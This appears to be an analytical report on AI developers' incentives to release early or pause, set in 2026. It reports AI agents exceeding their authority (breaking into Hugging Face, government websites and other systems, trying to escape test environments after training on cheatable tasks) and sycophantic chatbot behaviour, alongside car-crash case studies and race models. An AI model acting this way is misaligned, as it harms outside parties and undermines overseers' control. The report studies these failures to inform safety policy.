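Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models. It later revised that view, concluding that the models had also shown biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company's checks before release had not revealed how serious these problems could be.

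Anthropic comes closest to describing haste when it explains how it trained the models. By the spring of 2026, it was producing new practice tasks faster than its systems could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month and rebuilt the checking process. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks as having problems and put them back into use only after repairing them.

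To find out how much this mattered, researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to leave its test environment and attack other systems. Versions without this training did not behave as badly. Anthropic suspects that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the real incidents but doesn't think they were the only cause.

This is good evidence that unchecked training tasks can make a model harder to control, and that Anthropic produced tasks faster than it checked them. Anthropic does not say why it produced them so quickly. A race with OpenAI is a plausible reason, since more practice tasks can make a model more capable. But the company also gave up a month of changes to fix the problem before anyone outside knew about it.

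A similar incident at Britain's AISI also makes it harder to blame competition. AISI was testing Mythos 5 and had deliberately given it internet access when the model took a series of unauthorised actions. AISI has no product to sell, so commercial rivalry cannot explain how it set up the test.

### Neglect or immature methods?

Developers have a strong commercial reason to pay for control work, because few businesses would give an agent access to their files if it might ignore their instructions. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), promotes GPT-6 Astra as the world's most "intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists Control Room, a tool the company announced in November 2026 for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

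The incidents partly support this argument, because both companies had stronger safeguards on their products than on their tests. When OpenAI repeated its hacking tests with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main incidents. Hugging Face, which had played no part in OpenAI's tests, lacked the protections that paying customers had. This fits the evidence from other markets, since the organisations at risk from an internal test often buy nothing from the developer and may not know about the test.

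The companies can also argue that they failed because the science is young. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses in another company's software. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for its models' biased reasoning, and calls the field "unsettled science". More money might not have solved these problems by July.

But immature methods explain the models' misbehavior much better than they explain the lack of oversight, because the missing precautions did not require new science. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and its partner could have checked the connection before starting. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitoring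 after studying the incident. Even so, the company already had a version of it in July and was not using it on these tests.

OpenAI now says its stricter safety reviews slow its releases. Before July, it would have had a competitive reason to avoid that delay, but the public record does not show whether this reason affected its decisions.

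## Who is harmed by an early release, and how much falls on the developer?

A developer that releases a system early benefits soon, but any harm may come later and fall mostly on other people. Whether the developer gains overall depends partly on how much of that harm it bears.

### The calculation behind an early release

Suppose a company can launch a product now or spend two more months testing it. Launching now brings an extra gain, G, such as customers who would otherwise go to a rival. It also adds a probability p of a serious accident that would do total harm H. The company would bear a share f of that harm, through compensation, fines and lost sales. If it cares only about money, it launches early when:

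G > f × p × H

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an early launch earns a company an extra $50 million (G) but has a 2% chance (p) of causing $10 billion in harm (H), of which the company would bear 10% (f). The expected harm to society is $200 million. The company expects to bear only $20 million of that, so it expects a net gain of $30 million from launching early. If the extra $50 million comes from customers taken from a rival, society gets little benefit to offset the $200 million in expected harm.

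A larger f changes the decision:

| Share of the harm the company bears | Its expected loss | Best choice for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | Launch now |
| 25% | $50 million | Either |
| 50% | $100 million | Keep testing |

Competitive pressure raises G, the company's gain from releasing early. Without a close rival, the company might lose only $10 million from a two-month delay, and it would keep testing even if it bore just 10% of the harm.

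Delay and optimism also weaken the deterrent. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a $20 million loss in five years as a loss of about $12 million today, so it would have to bear 40% of the harm, instead of 25%, before waiting became worthwhile. If managers believe the added risk is 0.5% when it is really 2%, even a company that had to pay for all the harm would see no financial advantage in waiting.

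Real companies rarely know these numbers, and any price put on a death is controversial. But past accidents give some idea of how much developers pay and when.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

An early release exposes strangers to an unfinished product, much as testing a self-driving car on a public road does. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

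The National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. It relied instead on the employee in the driver's seat, whose phone was streaming a television show.

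Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying this let it put more test cars on the road. Uber knew that drivers sometimes used their phones. It had caught 18 of them doing so on video over about ten months, though it checked the recordings only occasionally. The company had no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety.

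The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

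Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. In May, it closed its Tempe operation, which had employed 254 test drivers. It resumed testing in December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash* says Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

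In December 2020, Uber sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora. The programme had lost nine months of road testing and much of its reputation because of the crash. But Uber was also losing a lot of money, and the pandemic had reduced demand for rides, so the crash only partly explains the sale.

After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. These precautions would have cost much less than losing the programme. Uber's earlier decision to use one driver is good evidence of haste, because its stated purpose was to run more cars. Uber was competing with Waymo, Google's sister company, but did not mention a rival when it gave that reason.

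### Cruise and the missing detail

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at around 7 miles per hour and severely injured her, according to Engadget's *GM’s Cruise fined $1.5 million for omitting details*.

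The car could not adequately check whether anyone was trapped before it moved. It is unclear whether Cruise knew of this weakness beforehand, so it may have been an honest error. The company's later conduct is easier to judge, because NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, found that two of Cruise's reports on the crash left out the dragging. According to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $1.5M for Failing to Report Crash Details*, the detail first appeared in a third report, a month after the crash. Regulators use such reports to decide whether similar cars are safe to stay on the road, so an incomplete report weakens that precaution for everyone else.

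California withdrew Cruise's permit for driverless cars about three weeks after the crash. ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024) reports that Cruise then suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. Federal regulators fined Cruise $1.5 million almost a year after the crash. California's utilities regulator fined it another $112,500, according to EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors’ Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations*.

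In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand the business, and growing competition. The two fines together came to less than 0.02% of that spending. Losing permission to operate harmed Cruise far more than the fines did, and competition added to that harm because Waymo kept its own cars on the road.

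### The GPT-4o update that pleased its users

Chatbots can do harm that is harder to see than a collision. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model encouraged users' doubts and anger and urged them to act impulsively, which could endanger people with mental health problems.

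OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its written principles for model behaviour discouraged it, but its release approval process did not include a test for it. Some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because its standard tests looked good and a small group of users had liked the model in a trial, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

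Those users' approval was poor evidence of safety because people tend to like flattery. The update had also made the model more responsive to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. A developer that competes for users' approval may therefore make the flattery worse, much as garages in New York competed by passing cars that should have failed. However, OpenAI does not mention a competitor or a deadline, so the case is a clearer example of cutting a safety corner than of competitive pressure causing it.

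OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the launch and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. The direct harm to OpenAI was therefore small, limited to some embarrassment and staff time for the repair. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If only one in 10,000 of them was in a mental health crisis, that would be 50,000 people. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many people the update harmed.

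### Lawsuits over ChatGPT and self-harm

Families and governments have since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes any harm to his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that release cannot have contributed. The suit concerns the earlier version of GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

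Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT strengthened the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself, or that it helped a gunman who attacked a university. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists eight new state lawsuits and five private ones for a single week in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three suits that month, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

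According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion, the largest specific demand among these cases, and alleges that OpenAI deliberately gave ChatGPT "sycophantic responses" to keep users hooked. The state filed the lawsuit on 17 November. If Oregon proved this allegation, the agreeableness that OpenAI called a mistake in one update would have been part of the product's design.

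If OpenAI thought it had a 10% chance of having to pay a $2 billion claim in full, its expected cost would be about $200 million, and any payment would come years after the conversations in question. Courts also have to decide how far a chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes, and the difficulty of deciding this protects developers whether or not they caused harm.

### Grok's images of real people

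At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, these requests surged from 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January 2026. The people in the pictures, mostly women, had not agreed to this, and many had never used Grok.

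The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days, and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and 23,000 appeared to depict children (reported in Silverman (2026), *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The second estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make the true number roughly a fifth higher or lower, though even the lower figure, about 18,000, would be an enormous amount of abuse. Judging someone's age from a picture adds more uncertainty.

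X had a clear occasion to look for this danger, because the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. The opinion article *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The article also cites a newspaper report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

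Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok on 23 November 2026. Oregon alleges that they did too little testing before release and lacked adequate filters and proper outside evaluation. It also alleges that they promoted a "Spicy" mode to distinguish Grok from competitors. If so, weak safeguards were part of what the company was selling, and it gained from them even if it saved no time. The company replied that people had deliberately broken its rules and worked hard to get around its protections, which it says it tightened promptly.

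The investigations have moved slowly. In January 2026 the European Commission began examining whether X had assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). The Commission can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (RTVE, *Bruselas abre expediente sancionador a X por las imágenes sexuales 'deepfake'*, 2026). The case was still open in early December. An earlier EU case against X, over issues including misleading verification badges, took two years to result in a €120 million fine. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies seven months later, in July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026).

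Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, also opened an investigation in January. By 14 October it had gathered its evidence but not decided whether X had broken the law. A gap in British law prevented it from investigating how the separate Grok app created illegal images. Ofcom still persuaded the company to restrict what the app could produce, first images of real people in revealing clothes and later pornography.

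Authorities in Canada, Brazil, California and elsewhere have opened investigations too. In France, Musk ignored a summons from prosecutors in April, according to CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*.

### Do these costs deter developers?

The developers all took some action quickly, but the larger costs came much later, if they came at all.

| Case | First response, and time since the harm began | Later consequence, and time since the harm began |
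|---|---|---|
| Uber | Stopped road tests, 1 day | Sold the programme, 2 years 9 months |
| Cruise | Lost its California permit, 3 weeks | Lost GM's funding, 14 months |
| GPT-4o update | Began withdrawing it, 4 days | Faced Oregon's claim over similar behaviour, 19 months |
| Grok images | Restricted the feature, 8 days | EU case still undecided, 11 months |

The car companies had the strongest reason to regret their mistakes. Each crash had an identifiable victim and a recorded cause, and regulators could take the cars off the road without waiting for a trial. Chatbot makers have mostly kept selling their products while courts and regulators work out what happened. In the formula, f was probably higher for the car companies, and they faced the consequences sooner.

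Company accounts give a rough idea of how much the Grok cases matter to the developer. By August 2026, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had set aside $354 million for lawsuits it expected to lose or settle (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). That sum also covers disputes over privacy and intellectual property (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026), so the Grok cases account for only part of it.

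The AI division had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 and lost $2.47 billion, according to Eastern Eye's *SpaceX IPO ahead; Elon Musk all set to turn trillionaire*. The whole $354 million is less than six weeks of the division's revenue and about a seventh of the quarter's loss. A company prepared to lose that much to compete in AI is unlikely to change its plans because of a legal bill of this size.

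An EU fine could be larger. SpaceX's total revenue in that quarter was $4.69 billion, so if the other quarters were similar and the Commission used the whole group's turnover, the maximum would be about $1.1 billion. Losing a market could cost even more. CNA reports that SpaceX warned investors in April that the investigations might shut it out of some countries, and said this had happened before.

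The companies' later actions also suggest that the consequences they faced had some effect, though an incomplete one. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good. But in October 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media tested the version of ChatGPT for teenagers with more than 200 messages that called for a crisis response. In a quarter of cases ChatGPT offered no source of help, according to Oregon's complaint. xAI added restrictions in January, but Reuters found in February that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said that the people in them had not consented, and NBC News found more such images in April.

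Both companies had reasons to act that did not depend on a court. OpenAI withdrew its update before anyone had sued over it, and AI developers tightened their controls within weeks of the agent incidents of July 2026. The damage to a company's reputation can also be out of proportion to the harm, as Alphabet may have found after Bard made a mistake about a telescope. But this damage is hard to predict, and managers deciding on a release may assume that it will happen to another company.

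Developers probably usually pay less than they did in these cases, because in each one somebody traced the harm to a product. When nobody traces the harm, as with many biased hiring decisions, the developer may pay nothing. Laws that make developers liable for more of the harm can increase f, but only if someone discovers the cause.

### Why a catastrophe may deter too little

A developer can lose only a limited amount, even in a disaster that would destroy it too, though it would seem to have every reason to avoid one.

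Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company is worth $500 billion and an early release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company and do $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm to the world is $10 billion. Even though the company would lose its entire value in the catastrophe, its expected loss is only $50 million, or 0.5% of the expected harm, so it would launch early for a gain of $60 million.

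Danger from rivals weakens the deterrent, so a more dangerous race gives each company less reason to be careful. If the company believes there is a 20% chance that someone else will cause a catastrophe whatever it does, its future is worth only 80% as much, and its expected loss from the early release falls to $40 million. A company that expects to go out of business unless it launches soon has even less to lose.

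The formula leaves out managers' concern for their own lives and families, which could make them much more cautious than a calculation about money suggests. But people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits. An average American's risk of dying in a road accident in a given year is close to 1 in 10,000, and few Americans give up driving because of it. A manager who accepts the same risk for a successful launch also imposes it on billions of people who gain nothing from the launch.

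Smaller accidents can at least teach a company the consequences of its mistakes. Uber put a second person back in its self-driving cars after one death. A catastrophe large enough to destroy the developer may leave no company to correct the mistake and no court able to make it pay damages.

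## What makes developers hold back while rivals press on?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on their most advanced models. No law required this, and the formula for an early release suggests that a developer with a close rival should rarely wait, because waiting loses customers while much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

### What the two companies stopped

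| Company | What it held back | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One kind of training, for two weeks (announced in August) | The Hugging Face break-in and the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments, for several weeks in the summer | Break-ins by Claude models during tests |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, in September | Further incidents involving its agents |
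| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, from November to at least January | A higher standard of security and alignment |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives both reasons for the first pause. Early evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

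More incidents preceded the September pause. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, an agent training on search tasks used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. Other agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Later that month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

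In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it to develop more capable ones, except in safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and expected more than 100 others to join them. Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

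### Fear, conscience or calculation?

Fear of another incident is the simplest explanation for OpenAI's pauses. After an accident, managers have reason to raise their estimate of the danger, and a second accident would be much harder to defend if the company had ignored the first. But this fear can prevent a catastrophe only if a smaller accident happens first and somebody notices it. OpenAI took about a week to discover the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic took months to discover some of its own incidents.

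Anthropic's November delay had a different origin. Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, and the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Conscience may therefore explain more of this delay, but self-interest could explain part of it too. One main purpose was to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who stole them would have the model without paying to train it, so better security protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public.

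The delay is also hard to check because, as Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The blogger thinks the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway.

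Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a six-week delay in training its latest model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because a major share index was adding Anthropic that day and funds that follow the index had to buy. But it does suggest that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss.

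The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than usual against its competitors. Another LessWrong reader, Roger Dearnaley, argued that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, and that Chinese companies seemed to be falling behind. If he is right, Anthropic slowed down when doing so carried less risk of losing ground to rivals, as the leader does in the 2013 race model.

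Coordination between developers explains little of why some hold back. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published one that also called for limits on AI development, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has described an agreement to pause. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

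Pressure from employees is harder to measure. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside or around Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

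Employees have some power over these decisions because AI companies compete to hire them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that almost every time a few recruits have done this, the other companies have become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety by staying at the front encourages other companies to go faster.

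### What happened in the meantime

Competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and said the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. Nikkei counted 16 models released by leading Chinese companies in September alone.

The two companies that paused also kept selling new products. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, between its two pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

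A developer that pauses can also lose little progress if the rest of its work is moving quickly. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that doubled its pace and then stopped all work for six weeks would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress over the year as before, and Anthropic delayed only one stage of its work.

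A longer delay earlier in the year attracted less attention. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If that is accurate, a company can accept a substantial loss to be cautious, though only Anthropic knows how long its lead was.

### When can two rivals both slow down?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that both risk a disaster once the leader's capability passes a safe level. Safety research raises that level. The firms care only about profit, which grows with a firm's own capability and shrinks as its rival's capability rises.

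Two firms that are level at the safe limit can race or keep to the pace of safety research. If both race, each firm's profits grow at the rate α − β, where α is the gain from its own progress and β the loss from its rival's. If both keep to the safe pace, which is a fraction g of full speed, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. When racing carries a constant risk of disaster, λ, the safe pace is at least as good for both firms if:

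λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose racing would raise each firm's profits by 20% a year, and safety research advances at half that pace of development. Slowing down enough for safety research to keep up would then lower each firm's profit growth by about 10 percentage points a year. This is worthwhile if racing carries more than about a 10% risk of disaster each year.

That comparison shows what would be best for both firms, but each must also be willing to do its part. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the danger is low. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium but constant racing is not.

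Only a high level of danger rules out racing, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. If two firms are level and one pauses, the other passes the safe limit just as quickly and exposes both to the danger, so the firm that paused loses profits without making anyone safer. A firm with a large lead can reduce the danger by stopping, and if the danger is great enough, this is worthwhile even though its rival will use the time to catch up.

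Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But racing could remain an equilibrium even if safety research advanced almost as fast as the firms could.

This may help explain why the pauses came in 2026. That summer's incidents gave developers reason to think the danger was greater than they had assumed, which could have moved them from the low range into the middle one. In that range, a public statement can matter even without an agreement, because it changes what a rival expects. In the model, however, a pause does not remove the danger from AI systems that are already above the safe level, so the firms remain at risk until safety research catches up.

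Hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. Suppose two firms agree to advance at half speed, and each can see the other's progress only after six months. A firm that secretly went at full speed would be three months of full-speed work ahead before its rival noticed. A longer delay would make cheating more attractive. According to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. If they keep such models for internal use, as some in the industry suggest, they may protect the public from misuse but make it harder for each firm to judge the other's progress.

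In this part of the model, a hidden system creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that this assumption understates the danger, because the system mainly responsible was an internal prototype. The model also has only two firms. With a third, if OpenAI and Anthropic paused and Google did not, Google would eventually set the level of danger for all three.

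### When does a safety rule help?

*To regulate or not* identifies conditions in which a government requirement that every developer take precautions would be unnecessary or harmful. In the model, companies need a fixed number of steps to reach a prize. A company can always follow safety procedures, always ignore them, or start safely and then copy its rival's last choice. Companies tend to imitate whichever strategy has been most successful.

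A company that ignores safety works s times as fast but has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything. When the prize is near and much larger than the income along the way, two thresholds matter:

- Two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if p > 1 − 1/s.
- Companies tend to choose safety without a rule if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If ignoring safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. The table shows average payoffs for three levels of risk, scaled so that each company gets 1 when both are safe.

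| Risk of a setback | Each of two unsafe companies | One unsafe company against a safe one | Effect of a rule requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 2.40 | Makes both companies worse off |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.50 | Makes both better off |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.30 | None, because they choose safety anyway |

At a 50% risk, an unsafe company gains by beating a safe one, so both tend to become unsafe and end up with 0.75 instead of 1. A rule is useful in this middle range. At a 20% risk, the companies would rather take the risk because they reach the prize sooner, and a rule would take away that benefit.

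The model's payoffs include only the companies' gains and losses. The pattern stays the same if a setback also hurts the other competitors, but a bystander who gains nothing from the race would judge the 20% case differently. If setbacks harmed the public more than speed benefited the companies, a rule would be worth having in that case too. The model therefore supports the objection that safety rules can delay real benefits, but it understates the case for rules when outsiders bear much of the harm.

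Unsafe companies in the model can also be caught, in which case they lose their income for that step. Neither threshold depends on the chance of being caught, because one step's income is trivial compared with a large prize that is close. Detection has much more effect in a long race, where companies earn most of their money along the way. Fines that seem adequate in an ordinary market might therefore deter nobody near the end of a race.

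### One company's restraint and a common rule

In Gan's model of three companies, one company can do little alone to reduce the risk of catastrophe. In his main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% when all three race. If each company contributes equally to the danger and one stops while the others carry on as before, the probability is still about 60%. The rule that is best for the three together lowers it to 6%. Arriving six weeks late, about the length of Anthropic's delay, would lower a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 31%. The figures are illustrative, but they explain why a company might want a rule for everyone and still do little without one.

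Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, a group that includes most of the leading American developers, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes it as a promise to "self-police". Gan's model suggests that the Accord won't change the speed of development, because checking that a company follows its own rules doesn't shrink the prize for being first or make the company pay for more of the harm it causes. The Accord could still make a given speed less dangerous, for example if an auditor noticed a company running hacking tests without its usual monitoring.

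Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, have a better chance of affecting how fast companies develop AI. If they could confirm that a rival had paused, a company would have less reason to fear that the rival was secretly advancing. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them, but thezvi reports that neither has given them the same access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators also need permission to publish what they find, since a rival can't respond to a pause that only the evaluators know about.

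OpenAI has offered another way to compare progress. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes OpenAI's plan to base shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. But 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has not explained who would enforce the thresholds.

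### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

Amodei wants the US Congress to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

This rule slows development most when self-improvement is strongest, because the time lost depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If the model makes researchers 20% faster, 90 days of work without it would have taken 75 days with it, so the company loses 15 days. If it makes them three times as fast, the company loses 60 days. By the same calculation, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait loses it just over two days in the first case and about nine in the second.

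Companies outside the United States would not have to wait. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, and would protect it by restricting exports of advanced chips. A company that released three models a year and lost 15 days on each would lose a month and a half a year, and the lead could survive that for a few years. If it lost 60 days on each, the lead could disappear within one or two years unless China slowed down as well. Without Chinese participation, the rule would be hardest to keep in the conditions it is meant for.

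### Testing, fines and liability

Mandatory testing before release would make speed less of an advantage, because a company waiting for its results would know that its domestic rivals had to wait for theirs too. Under Amodei's proposal, government agencies or licensed outside testers would look for dangers such as hacking and loss of control, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. Licensed testers would need protection from the commercial pressure that apparently made New York's garages lenient.

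Existing laws rely more on disclosure and fines. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is too small to outweigh a valuable head start, although publication may bring other pressure. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. If it expected a one in five chance of that fine, its expected cost would be $300 million. That might deter it from skipping a test for an ordinary product, but not for one it expected to dominate the market.

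Liability makes a developer bear a larger share of the harm it causes. It works best for harms that courts can trace to a company that can afford to pay. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, argues that the legal consequences of releasing a harmful model would be "incredible", and dismisses fears about AI as a distraction that does not justify regulation. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and opposes letting a company escape liability just because it followed the rules. Such an exemption would reduce the developer's share of the harm again, and could give it less reason to take precautions that the law does not list.

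### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

Competition law limits what rivals can agree among themselves. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would make buildings less safe, but the court rejected this defence. An agreement among AI companies to delay their products could face a similar challenge.

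Regulators have good reasons to be suspicious of safety agreements between rivals, because companies that are allowed to discuss how much safety to provide can also agree to provide less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirements. Each company can generally decide by itself to slow down, and legislation can require all of them to do so without a private agreement.

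Critics fear that the largest companies would write such legislation to suit themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against the officials who would enforce it, and that rules only rich companies can afford would keep others out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies. This would protect firms that intend to stay small, but a firm trying to join the leaders would face tests and delays that the leaders did not face at the same level.

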